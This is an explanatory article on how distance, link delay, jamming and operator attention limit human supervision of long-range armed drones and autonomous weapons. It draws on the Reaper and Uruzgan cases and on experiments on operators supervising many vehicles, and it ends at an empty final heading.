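# Long-range autonomous weapons and the operator's loss of situational awareness

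## How distance and mission length limit supervision

A long-range autonomous weapon is a missile, drone or uncrewed vessel that travels far from its operators and can find and attack a target without a further human command. Armed forces have used simpler weapons with autonomous modes for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and those weapons are usually close to the people who supervise them. When a weapon flies for five hours or patrols for weeks far from its operators, they may have no current picture of its surroundings and no way to call it back for much of the mission. The unsupervised period is the part of a mission in which no human can both observe the weapon and stop it in time.

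The longer the time between identifying a target and striking it, the more the scene can change. A truck that an analyst identified at noon may be parked beside a clinic by five. Whether anyone finds out before the strike depends on the weapon's speed and altitude, the radio link, and what else the operator is doing.

### What counts as autonomous

The most widely used definitions in the United States come from the Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need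 an Overhaul* reports that the White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so these definitions may change.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in much the same way. A weapon is autonomous if sensor readings trigger the use of force by matching a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. Autonomous navigation alone does not qualify. A cruise missile that steers itself for two hours towards coordinates a planner entered is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even though nobody may be able to watch it on the way.

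In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) classifies systems by what happens when the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it continues unless somebody intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

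The terms "operator-supervised" and "on the loop" match only roughly, because the first describes how engineers designed a weapon and the second describes what a person can do at a given moment. Scharre uses the example of a household thermostat. While the owner is out, it runs with nobody able to correct it, but if the owner can check and change it from a phone, it runs under supervision. On a long flight, a drone can switch between these conditions several times without any change to its software.

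Autonomy and supervision should be considered separately. A semi-autonomous missile with no data link flies unsupervised for a long time, during which the chosen target may move or civilians may arrive. An autonomous weapon without a data link carries the same risks and may also select the wrong thing to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between AI that guides a weapon after it loses its connection and AI that controls an entire engagement.

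### Range, endurance and the operator's picture

Range is how far a weapon can travel from its launch point, and endurance is how long it can stay in operation. The trade press confuses both with autonomy. Mahon notes in *I, Robot?* that drone specifications often list "an autonomy of x hours", where the figure means flight time and is unrelated to who chooses the target. The distance over which an operator can control the weapon is separate from both range and endurance. It depends on the data link, which is the radio, satellite or acoustic connection that carries sensor data to the operator and commands to the weapon.

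Long range alone does not prevent supervision. A pilot can control an armed aircraft on another continent by satellite, as crews of the American Reaper drone do. A landmine has no range, yet *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, classes it among the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons and notes that human supervision of it is impossible. The difficulty is the mine's endurance, since it stays active while the people around it come and go.

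A good link protects the operator's situational awareness. The usual definition comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives its three levels as perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. For example, an operator watching a road through a drone's camera perceives eight vehicles, comprehends that they are buses carrying civilians and not army transport, and projects that they will reach the bridge, which is the target, about when the drone does. If the image freezes, she may still perceive the vehicles but be unable to project when they will reach the bridge. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) identified attention and working memory as critical limits on how people acquire this awareness, so it can fail even when the link works perfectly.

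### Four ways to lose supervision

The most predictable cause is the curve of the Earth. Most radio links that carry live video need a nearly clear line between the two antennas. The standard approximation for the greatest distance is

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For straight-line sight the factor would be about 3.57; it rises to 4.12 because the lower atmosphere normally bends radio waves slightly downwards. The formula assumes smooth ground, so hills shorten the distance.

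Suppose a drone flies 1,000 km to its target at 180 km/h, which takes about 5.6 hours. The control station has an antenna 10 m high and no relay.

| Flight altitude | Direct contact ends at | Time in contact | Time left without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | about 239 km | about 1.3 hours | about 4.2 hours |
| 100 m | about 54 km | about 0.3 hours | about 5.3 hours |

At 3,000 m, the operator loses contact with the drone for roughly three quarters of the flight. At 100 m, contact ends after 18 minutes, leaving the operator without a link for 95 per cent of the flight. A planner might still prefer the low route, because the horizon that cuts the operator's link also hides the drone from radars on the ground, which helps it survive.

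Raising the station's antenna from 10 m to 100 m adds only 28 km of range. To keep direct contact over the full 1,000 km, the drone would have to fly at about 57 km, far above any ordinary aircraft. Relays extend contact much further. Two aircraft at 3,000 m can reach each other over about 451 km, so one relay aircraft near the edge of the station's horizon extends contact with a drone at the same height to about 690 km, and two relays cover the whole route. A satellite can also cover it without relay aircraft. The unsupervised hours in the table therefore result from distance without a relay, and they would return if an enemy shot down or jammed the relay.

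Delay is a different problem, because the operator still has a picture and control, but both are late. Control becomes less direct as the delay grows. Distance causes almost none of the delay, since a radio signal covers 1,000 km in about three milliseconds. Compressing video, passing it through relays and waiting for a free slot on a crowded channel take far longer, and a satellite hop adds more delay. Boulanin and colleagues say the latency between the user's decision and the weapon's execution of it can range from milliseconds to minutes.

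An enemy or the weapon's own side may also cut the link deliberately. An enemy can jam it by drowning the signal in noise, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. When the link fails, the vehicle enters a state that operators call lost link and follows instructions that its planners stored beforehand. The weapon's own side may choose radio silence because a transmitter gives away its position to anyone listening. Supervision requires communication in both directions. A weapon that receives but does not transmit can still obey an abort command, the operator's order to stop an attack already under way, but the operator would have to give that order without seeing the scene. If only the weapon's transmissions get through, the operator can see a mistake happening but cannot stop it.

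Supervision depends on the operator's attention, and people are poor at monitoring machines that usually work. Boulanin and colleagues describe how operators who find a system reliable turn to other tasks and watch it less closely, an effect that is worst when one person handles several systems. Long missions make monitoring harder because attention fades over the hours. After American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, their commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments have since measured how much awareness operators lose when they supervise several vehicles.

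The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, offer a rule of thumb that proper attention takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. A single drone with a single payload therefore needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. Industry is moving toward fewer operators. The American company Anduril, quoted in Just Security, plans teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator". The gap between 21 people and one is wide, although the rule is only a heuristic and better software may reduce the number of people needed.

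### When an intervention can still work

These causes act together, and a simple condition shows how. Start the clock when something happens that ought to stop the attack: a bus pulls up at the target, say, or the weapon begins to track the wrong ship. An intervention can succeed only if

time left before the strike > delay to the operator + time to notice + time to regain awareness + time to decide + delay back

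The last term includes the time the weapon needs to carry out the order. The condition builds on Scharre, who treats the time between a failure and its correction as a key element of risk. He says this time comes from communication delays and the time a person needs to understand the problem and choose a response.

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a bus arrives at the target three minutes before impact, when the drone is 9 km away. The picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 30 seconds to notice the bus, 45 to work out what is going on and 20 to decide. The abort command takes another 2 seconds. The total is 99 seconds, which leaves 81 to spare. If the bus arrives when the drone is 4 km away, only 80 seconds remain, and the strike goes ahead even though the operator is watching and the link is working.

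In the case of the bus at three minutes, suppose a weaker link sends the operator a still image every two minutes instead of live video. In the worst case, the bus arrives just after an image has been sent, and nearly 120 seconds pass before the next one. The total rises to about 219 seconds and the intervention fails, although the drone flew no faster and the operator was no slower. Distance shortens the usable response time because the scene and the weapon's speed fix the time before the strike, and every relay, queue and missed update uses up part of it before a person has begun to think.

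The time people need to understand a situation and respond is hard to shorten. Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is the standard warning. The airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disengaged, and within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly identified what they had lost. According to Scharre, the aircraft was flying normally at that point and there was no emergency. The pilots still misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. They were in the cockpit, with no link delay. An operator who regains contact with a drone after four hours starts from a worse position, though she has the simpler option of calling off the attack.

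Speed can make supervision ineffective at any distance. Scharre describes the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic as an "illusion of control" if the driver is not paying attention, and the same is true of an abort button that nobody could press in time. The harm from a missed intervention depends on how much damage the weapon can do before someone regains control, which Scharre calls its damage potential. A single-use drone can make one mistake, while an uncrewed bomber can make many over a wide area. A fleet that shares one software flaw can repeat the same mistake in many places at once, so a launch of a hundred cheap drones with such a flaw may be more worrying than the bomber.

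### How old the picture is

Operators usually have a delayed picture, rather than a live view or no view at all. The age of information is the time since the newest observation they hold. If an update arrives every ten minutes, this age ranges from near zero just after an update to ten minutes just before the next, plus any delay in the link. In ten minutes, the drone in the example travels 30 km and a car at 60 km/h travels 10 km. Displaying the last known position without its age can lead operators to treat it as current.

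Target information can also become outdated before launch. Just Security gives the hypothetical case of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation is a specific target group, so the weapons count as semi-autonomous. By the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the original human choice no longer covers what it attacks, or covers it only nominally.

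The Pentagon's treatment of homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch has the same weakness. The Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. This relies on a forecast, which may be very good for a one-minute flight. Over the 5.6 hours of the example, the forecast is of little use against anything that can move unless someone updates the weapon on the way. It is much more reliable for a fixed target such as a radar station or a bridge, though it does not cover who will be on the bridge.

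### Controls that do not depend on the link

If supervision can fail for hours, other measures have to limit what the weapon does during that time. Boulanin and colleagues divide these measures into three kinds.

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict the types of target, the area and duration of operation, and the effects of the warhead. They include fail-safe mechanisms that deactivate the weapon or send it back.
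- Controls on the environment keep civilians and friendly forces out of the area, for example through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to need limits on the weapon's settings, limits on where it operates, and human supervision, with more reliance on the others where one is weak. Only supervision needs a working link during the attack, so a long unsupervised period means relying more on the other two. They conclude that weapons that run for long periods need narrower target profiles and tighter spatial limits, because the chance that something has changed grows with time. Governments at the United Nations talks in Geneva have also considered legal limits on duration and area.

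The environment around a target is hard to control at long range. A navy can declare an exclusion zone at sea and warn ships away, but a force striking a town 1,000 km inside enemy territory cannot put up fences there and may not know who has entered the area since the last satellite pass. Even close to home, fences and warning signs did so little to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines that states prohibited the mines by treaty in 1997.

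According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all current autonomous weapons in real time, many of the weapons do not move, and armed forces use most of them only where there are no civilians or where they have taken steps to keep civilians out. This experience comes from short distances and small areas, so it provides little evidence about supervising a drone five hours from its base. The ICRC also warns that the trend towards offensive weapons and wider sets of targets could erode these limits.

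Intermittent supervision can still be useful. Boulanin and colleagues observe that, if no enemy interferes, a weapon in transit may need less supervision than one that is armed and searching for targets. In the example, a relay that covered only the last 60 km would give the operator 20 minutes of live contact before the strike. The preceding four hours without contact would matter much less if the drone could not attack anything on the way.

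As a fail-safe, planners could program the drone to turn back if the link is not working 60 km from the target. This would protect the bus, but the enemy could then send every drone home by jamming the last 60 km. Military planners will be reluctant to accept that, and the Department of Defense states that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Commanders facing an enemy that is good at jamming therefore need the rule most but also have the strongest reason to switch it off.

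## Armed aircraft controlled over a satellite link: the Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that carries cameras, missiles and bombs and can fly for about a day. The Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, are the best-known armed aircraft that crews fly from another continent. The crew selects each target and gives the command to fire, so neither aircraft is an autonomous weapon. They are a useful test of supervision because the crew is very far away but the link normally works throughout the flight. If a crew with live video still misunderstands the scene, range alone cannot be the reason.

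The United States first launched a Hellfire missile from a Predator in February 2001 and sent armed Predators to Afghanistan shortly after the attacks of 11 September, according to *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, at least 20 countries had armed drones of some kind.

### How long a command takes

Reaper crews usually reach the aircraft through a geostationary satellite, which orbits once a day and so stays above the same point on the equator. It has to be 35,786 km up to do this. A radio signal travels at about 299,792 km per second, so the shortest trip up to the satellite and down to the aircraft takes

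2 × 35,786 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 0.24 seconds

When the operator turns the camera, her command takes 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft, and the picture takes another 0.24 seconds to come back. She therefore sees the result at least 0.48 seconds after giving the command. If the satellite is low on the horizon for both the aircraft and the ground station, the longer path raises this minimum to about 0.56 seconds.

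A crew in Nevada cannot reach Afghanistan through a single geostationary satellite because the Earth is in the way, so their commands first go by cable to a satellite station in Europe. Light in glass fibre travels at roughly 200,000 km per second, so 10,000 km of cable adds about 0.05 seconds each way. Encrypting the commands, compressing the video, and waiting for enough data to show a steady picture add further delay. Accounts of Predator and Reaper operations commonly put the total delay at between one and two seconds, although it varies with the equipment and the route.

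The satellite link's two-second round-trip delay matters little while the crew is watching a parked lorry, but it matters more once a missile is in the air. The crew guides a laser-guided Hellfire by holding a laser spot on the target, and can steer it away by moving the spot to open ground. If a child walks into view 15 seconds before impact, the delay leaves the crew 13 seconds to notice, decide and move the laser. That may be enough if they are already staring at the spot. If the child appears three seconds before impact, the remaining second would almost certainly not be enough.

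Satellites in lower orbits shorten the delay. At 550 km, a common height for communications satellites, the shortest trip up and down takes under 4 milliseconds. GA-ASI's *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* says that such a link significantly reduced latency in early tests on a Reaper. This claim comes from the aircraft's manufacturer, but the physics supports it. Strike drones in Ukraine have also used commercial satellite links.

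### Why a local crew handles take-off and landing

The delay is most dangerous close to the ground. If a gust tips the wing as the aircraft approaches the runway, the distant pilot sees it a second late, and the correction takes another second to arrive. By then the gust may have passed, and the correction can tip the aircraft the other way. Each further correction can make the swing larger, and the aircraft is too low to recover.

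For this reason, a crew near the runway traditionally flew the take-off over a direct radio link, then handed the aircraft to the distant crew and took it back for the landing. The air forces call this local team and its equipment the launch and recovery element. AIN (2018), an aviation news outlet, reported that the Reapers then in service needed manual control for take-off and landing, while GA-ASI had designed the newer MQ-9B to do both automatically. In a demonstration, a crew about 300 miles away used only a satellite link to taxi an MQ-9B and start six automatic take-offs and landings.

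With automation, the aircraft's computer makes the rapid corrections without any link delay, while the distant crew monitors it and can intervene. The US Air Force has since brought automatic take-off and landing to the Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that a deployment that once needed about 55 maintainers and several ground stations can now be done with 10 people and a pallet and a half of gear.

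Removing the local crew also removes the risk of handing over control between crews. The U.S. Air Force reported that in a 2015 accident, a generator failed about 80 minutes into a flight and the distant crew asked a nearby launch and recovery crew to take over. The aircraft stalled as soon as the new crew assumed control. The original crew took it back, but three flight control assemblies had failed by then and the aircraft crashed. The generator failure started the emergency, so the handover was not the only cause. However, a force without local crews loses people who could take control by direct radio if the satellite link failed.

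### What happens when the link fails

The stored instructions for a lost link differ between aircraft and missions, but the usual sequence is:

1. The aircraft detects the loss. Its computer expects regular signals from the control station and treats the link as lost when none has arrived for a set time. The crew sees a frozen picture or flight data that has stopped changing.
2. The autopilot switches to a preset route. It climbs or descends to a safe height and flies towards a holding point, often near the base. The crew has to update this route during the mission, because a path that was safe two hours ago may now cross a mountain or a border.
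3. The crew tries to reconnect. They may restart equipment, change channels or ask another control station to try. A local crew can attempt direct contact once the aircraft is within radio range.
4. The aircraft returns or crashes. If somebody regains control, they can land it. Otherwise it circles until it runs out of fuel, preferably over empty ground.

The Reaper does not fire its weapons during this procedure, because firing requires a command from the crew. US policy also bars a semi-autonomous weapon from choosing new targets when communications fail. The main dangers are a crash in a populated area, a collision, and the loss of an armed aircraft in another country.

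The procedure relies on the autopilot and the stored route working when nobody can check them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator that in May 2009 lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground. The aircraft never came back to base, and nobody found a crash site. A month earlier, another Predator had lost contact and crashed with a Hellfire missile on board, according to the Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009).

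On 13 September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its operators. They had lost positive control, which Harwood explains in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The Reaper should then have flown its emergency route, but it headed towards the border with Tajikistan.

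The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram, north of Kabul, as a last resort. The fighter's Sidewinder missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into a remote mountainside. The fullest account is Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which draws on Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks disclosed and the New York Times reported. The Air Force's first statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, does not mention that the controller regained the link. It says there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property.

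An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian magazine, in *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that commanders ordered the Reaper shot down only after exhausting all options to regain control. The Air Force did not know at the time why control had been lost. The case is a warning against treating lost-link instructions as a guaranteed fail-safe, since a pilot had to fly close to the aircraft to stop it. He could do so because American aircraft flew freely over Afghanistan. Over territory with strong air defences, commanders could not count on being able to send a fighter after a stray drone.

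### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, in central Afghanistan, after a Predator crew had followed them for hours over a working satellite link. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) says that the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. The number of dead remains uncertain, and a later Los Angeles Times article, *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, gives at least 15 for what is evidently the same strike.

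Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) recounts how the operation began before dawn, when helicopters took an American special forces team towards the village of Khod. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack the team and its Afghan partners, so the commander on the ground had some reason to worry about approaching vehicles. He could not see them himself and depended on radio reports from the Predator's crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages.

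Citing the official investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the Predator crew tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that the military as a whole, including a gunship that left when it ran low on fuel, watched them for more than four hours.

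Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, quotes McHale's report and the witnesses at length, so readers can compare what people saw in the video with the information that reached the ground team.

| Local time | What the crew or analysts reported | What the crew told the ground team |
|---|---|---|
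| 05:34 | A man with a possible rifle | A possible rifle |
| 05:36–05:38 | Analysts reported one child, then two | Two possible children |
| 05:41 | The crew thought they saw men throw somebody into the pickup | Potential use of human shields |
| 07:10 | Analysts judged that the vehicles were leaving the area | The crew did not pass this on |
| After 07:30 | Analysts counted 21 men, no women and two possible children, later one adolescent | The count, with the crew's own guess of "early teens" |

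The crew reported the possible rifle at once but challenged the reports of children. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot later told McHale that he used the word "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of an analyst's report. That rule would have been reasonable if he had applied the same doubt to signs of hostility, but he reported the supposed human shields without consulting the analysts.

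The analysts were right about the children, but they counted no women when there were women among the passengers. A camera at around 14,000 feet gave them a narrow and fairly poor picture. Some of the failure was therefore in perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness, and a better camera might have helped.

Much of the loss of situational awareness was in comprehension, which sharper pictures would have helped less. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the camera operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When nobody could see large weapons, the crew speculated that the passengers were sitting on parts of a mortar. Once the crew had settled on an attack as the explanation, both ordinary behaviour and missing evidence seemed to them to support it.

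Shortly before 07:00, two F-15E jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The analysts in Florida thought the vehicles were leaving and were too far away to be flanking (circling round to attack from the side). The crew thought the vehicles might be flanking and kept looking for a road that led back towards the village. The pilot defended this as the most conservative call because it kept American troops safe. A member of McHale's team, a former brigade commander, had understood a conservative call to mean holding fire. Both meanings are valid, but only the commander on the ground could decide which risk to accept, and he never received the analysts' view.

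Projection of the vehicles' movement also failed. A member of McHale's team put them about 5.5 km from Khod when first seen and 15 km away when the helicopters struck. Estimates of how soon they could reach the village ranged from the ground commander's 15 to 20 minutes to one helicopter pilot's figure of about three hours. A colonel at Bagram who pressed for a strike believed the vehicles were getting closer. An indicator on his video screen showed their direction of travel, but he told investigators he had missed it.

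The special forces command post in Kandahar had a chance to prevent the attack. Soon after 08:00, a military lawyer there watched the video and advised that it showed no grounds for an airstrike. Officers at the post agreed to have helicopters stop the vehicles so troops could search them. The ground commander did not know this. To reach him, the command post would have had to send a typed message to the Predator crew in Nevada, who would radio his air controller, who would ask him to switch on his satellite phone.

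The ground commander testified that he reported his decision to strike between 08:20 and 08:30. McHale's team could not confirm this, because the transcripts they had of his reports ended at 06:50. The officer then on duty in Kandahar said he would have stopped the attack if he had known about it. The link between Nevada and the aircraft, with its delay of a second or two, had worked all night, but communication failed between the headquarters and its own commander in the same country.

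The helicopter crews came closest to the vehicles. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the crews, it had become a report of troops already under attack. Their own radio call described trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban. The Predator did not fire. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Kiowa helicopter fired Hellfire missiles and rockets, then stopped when its crew saw brightly coloured clothing that indicated women and children.

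In his report, McHale blamed inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew and poor analysis by two command posts. Four officers received reprimands and two received lesser admonishments. The U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) lists failures of communication, experience and decision-making on the ground and in the air, which spreads responsibility more widely. The details support this wider view. The night officer in Kandahar, who had been in post for three weeks, watched without questioning the reports while his senior officers slept. None of the many people who could see the video had the job of testing whether their shared interpretation of it was true.

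### Moving the supervisor into the air

Another way to supervise a distant drone is to put its controller in a nearby aircraft. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and carry sensors or weapons for them. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. First flights test handling and basic systems, so they provide little evidence of how well a fighter pilot could supervise such aircraft in combat.

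Birkeland (2018), in *The Concept of Autonomy and the Changing Character of War*, describes the idea under its older name, "loyal wingman". A pilot in an F-35 might direct drones that gather information or deliver weapons. He expects enemies to disrupt the satellite links that drones could rely on over Afghanistan. A direct link between aircraft avoids the satellite, and by the formula given earlier, two aircraft at 10,000 m have a radio horizon of about 824 km. Jamming and weak transmitters would shorten that range, but the pilot would not have to fly right beside the drone.

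Reducing the delay can be important in air combat. Birkeland estimates that a trained fighter pilot takes about 0.3 seconds to react and roughly 0.6 seconds to choose a response, or 0.9 seconds in total. A two-second satellite delay would more than triple that total. In those two seconds, two jets approaching each other at a combined 500 m per second would close by a kilometre. A direct radio signal travels 50 km in less than a thousandth of a second, though its equipment adds some delay.

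The F-35 pilot also has to fly, watch for missiles and keep track of other aircraft. She does this alone, while a Predator crew had a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence analyst. If she looks at the drone's display once every ten seconds, she will see an event five seconds late on average, which is more than the two seconds that the direct link saves. To match a distant crew that watches continuously, she would have to look about every four seconds. Alarms could draw her attention sooner, but only to events that the designers had anticipated. Controlling several drones would divide her attention further.

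The gain from the short link also depends on who authorises the weapons. The Air Force has said that a person will decide when these aircraft use lethal force, but that person need not be the pilot. Birkeland notes that a military can keep the authority at a higher level or remove a drone's ability to use force. If the pilot has the authority, she can make the decision and send it over the short link. If she has to ask a distant headquarters, the request may still go by satellite, and the officers who answer it will know less about the scene than she does.

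A nearby pilot may also start from a false account of the target, as the Kiowa crews did in Uruzgan. She can correct it only if she has time to look before anyone fires, and she has very little time in a fast jet in defended airspace. A larger crewed aircraft is a compromise. Birkeland describes motherships that carry smaller drones into the area and control them. A crewed mothership could carry operators who do not also have to fly, so they would keep the short link and could give the drones their full attention. But a large aircraft is easier to shoot down and would have to stay further from the enemy.

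## Experiments on operators who supervise many vehicles

A pilot who directs several drones, or a ground operator who directs ten, does what engineers call supervisory control. She sets goals, monitors the automation and intervenes when needed, without steering continuously. Since the 1990s, researchers have used simulators and field trials to measure how well people do this work. Their results help estimate the human terms in the timing condition given earlier: the time needed to notice a change, regain awareness and decide.

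### The out-of-the-loop effect

People who let a machine do a task for them are slower to take over if the machine fails. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a car-navigation task. One group worked unaided, and the others had an expert system (a program that applies stored rules). The program recommended a route to one of these groups, acted once a second group agreed, acted unless a third group vetoed its choice, and decided alone for a fourth.

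Endsley and Kiris then made the program fail. Participants who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and understood the situation less well. They could still perceive the basic facts, so the loss was mainly in comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. Participants who had kept some control lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who only watch information have less reason to work out what it means.

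A weapon's error can be harder to notice than the failure in the navigation task. The user of a route planner can tell when it stops giving advice, but a missile that has locked on to the wrong ship may look normal on the operator's screen, so she has to discover the error before she can correct it.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

Robotics researchers proposed a simple formula for the number of ground robots that one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to drones:

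FO = NT/IT + 1

Fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles one operator can handle, and the formula for it is FO = NT/IT + 1. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator has time to deal with NT/IT others, and the added 1 is the unattended vehicle.

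Suppose each drone can run for 600 seconds and then needs 80 seconds of attention. The formula gives

FO = 600/80 + 1 = 8.5

so one person could handle eight drones. This assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because she has not realised that it needs help. If the two kinds of waiting add up to 120 seconds for each problem, the formula gives

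FO = 600/(80 + 120) + 1 = 4

The drones are as reliable as before and the operator works as fast, but she can handle only half as many.

The revised formula counts waiting as operator time, even though an operator who has overlooked a drone may be idle. Cummings and Mitchell reason that a waiting drone is already performing badly and the operator should be dealing with it. They present the result as an upper limit on the number of vehicles one operator can supervise, not an exact prediction. The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent, so it fits ten separate drones better than a swarm.

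To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine were serving officers or members of an officer training programme, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones on real missions. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so a strike lasting hours fitted into each session.

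Three participants used each of the four versions of the planning software. The simplest version listed the schedule in a table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, much like what Scharre calls a human on the loop.

On average, participants took 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone's problem. A drone waited 35 seconds when in a queue, but 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Typical lapses included forgetting to arm and fire a drone, which left it circling near its target, or letting one fly into a danger area. These lapses accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

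Adding the measured waits to the formula cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by between 36 per cent, for the software that fired automatically, and 67 per cent. Operators using the automatic version had less to do but still overlooked problems. Across all groups, the average lapse was nearly nine times as long as the veto window. In the earlier example of the bus that arrives three minutes before impact, an operator who overlooked it for 264 seconds would notice it about 84 seconds after the strike.

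The group that received suggestions, which were meant to reduce workload, had particular trouble in the busier session. They fixated on smoothing out busy periods that the software predicted, and kept asking to reschedule attacks while other drones needed help.

The figure of 264 seconds is only a rough guide. Cummings and Mitchell recorded a lapse when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so some of the recorded lapses may have been time spent thinking. The lapses also varied widely in length, and only three people used each version. The researchers could not separate the time people needed to reorient themselves from the rest of the interaction time. This matters because reorientation may take longest when an operator has had no contact with a weapon for hours.

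### Redirecting missiles in flight

Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can accept a new target after launch, so a controller on the ground or on a ship can follow their progress and redirect them as the battle changes. Cummings describes a simulator for this job with two screens, one of which shows a map of every missile and target.

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The personnel had to send missiles to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had significantly worse situational awareness. The researchers did not test any number between 12 and 16, so the number at which performance began to fall is uncertain. The researchers compared the result with studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with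 10 or 11.

They also proposed a limit based on utilisation, the percentage of time an operator is busy with a task. This limit does not depend on the number of missiles. Performance fell markedly once utilisation passed about 70 per cent, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies that found the same threshold. A planner could use it to judge a control station for a new weapon, though utilisation does not include time spent simply watching the screen.

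Other experiments have found much lower limits. In a 2004 simulator study, Nelson compared operators who monitored three drones with operators who monitored five. Those monitoring five performed significantly worse and had a significantly higher workload. The limit in the Tomahawk experiment was probably higher because a missile that flies itself along a planned route may need a person only when its target changes.

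The claim that one person can control 16 weapons therefore means little unless we also know what she has to do for each. If the operator in the example above also had to check every target area for civilians, and this raised the interaction time from 80 to 240 seconds, the formula would give 3.5 drones, even with no waiting. A force can make its operators look more productive by leaving out that check.

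### Four hours with very little to do

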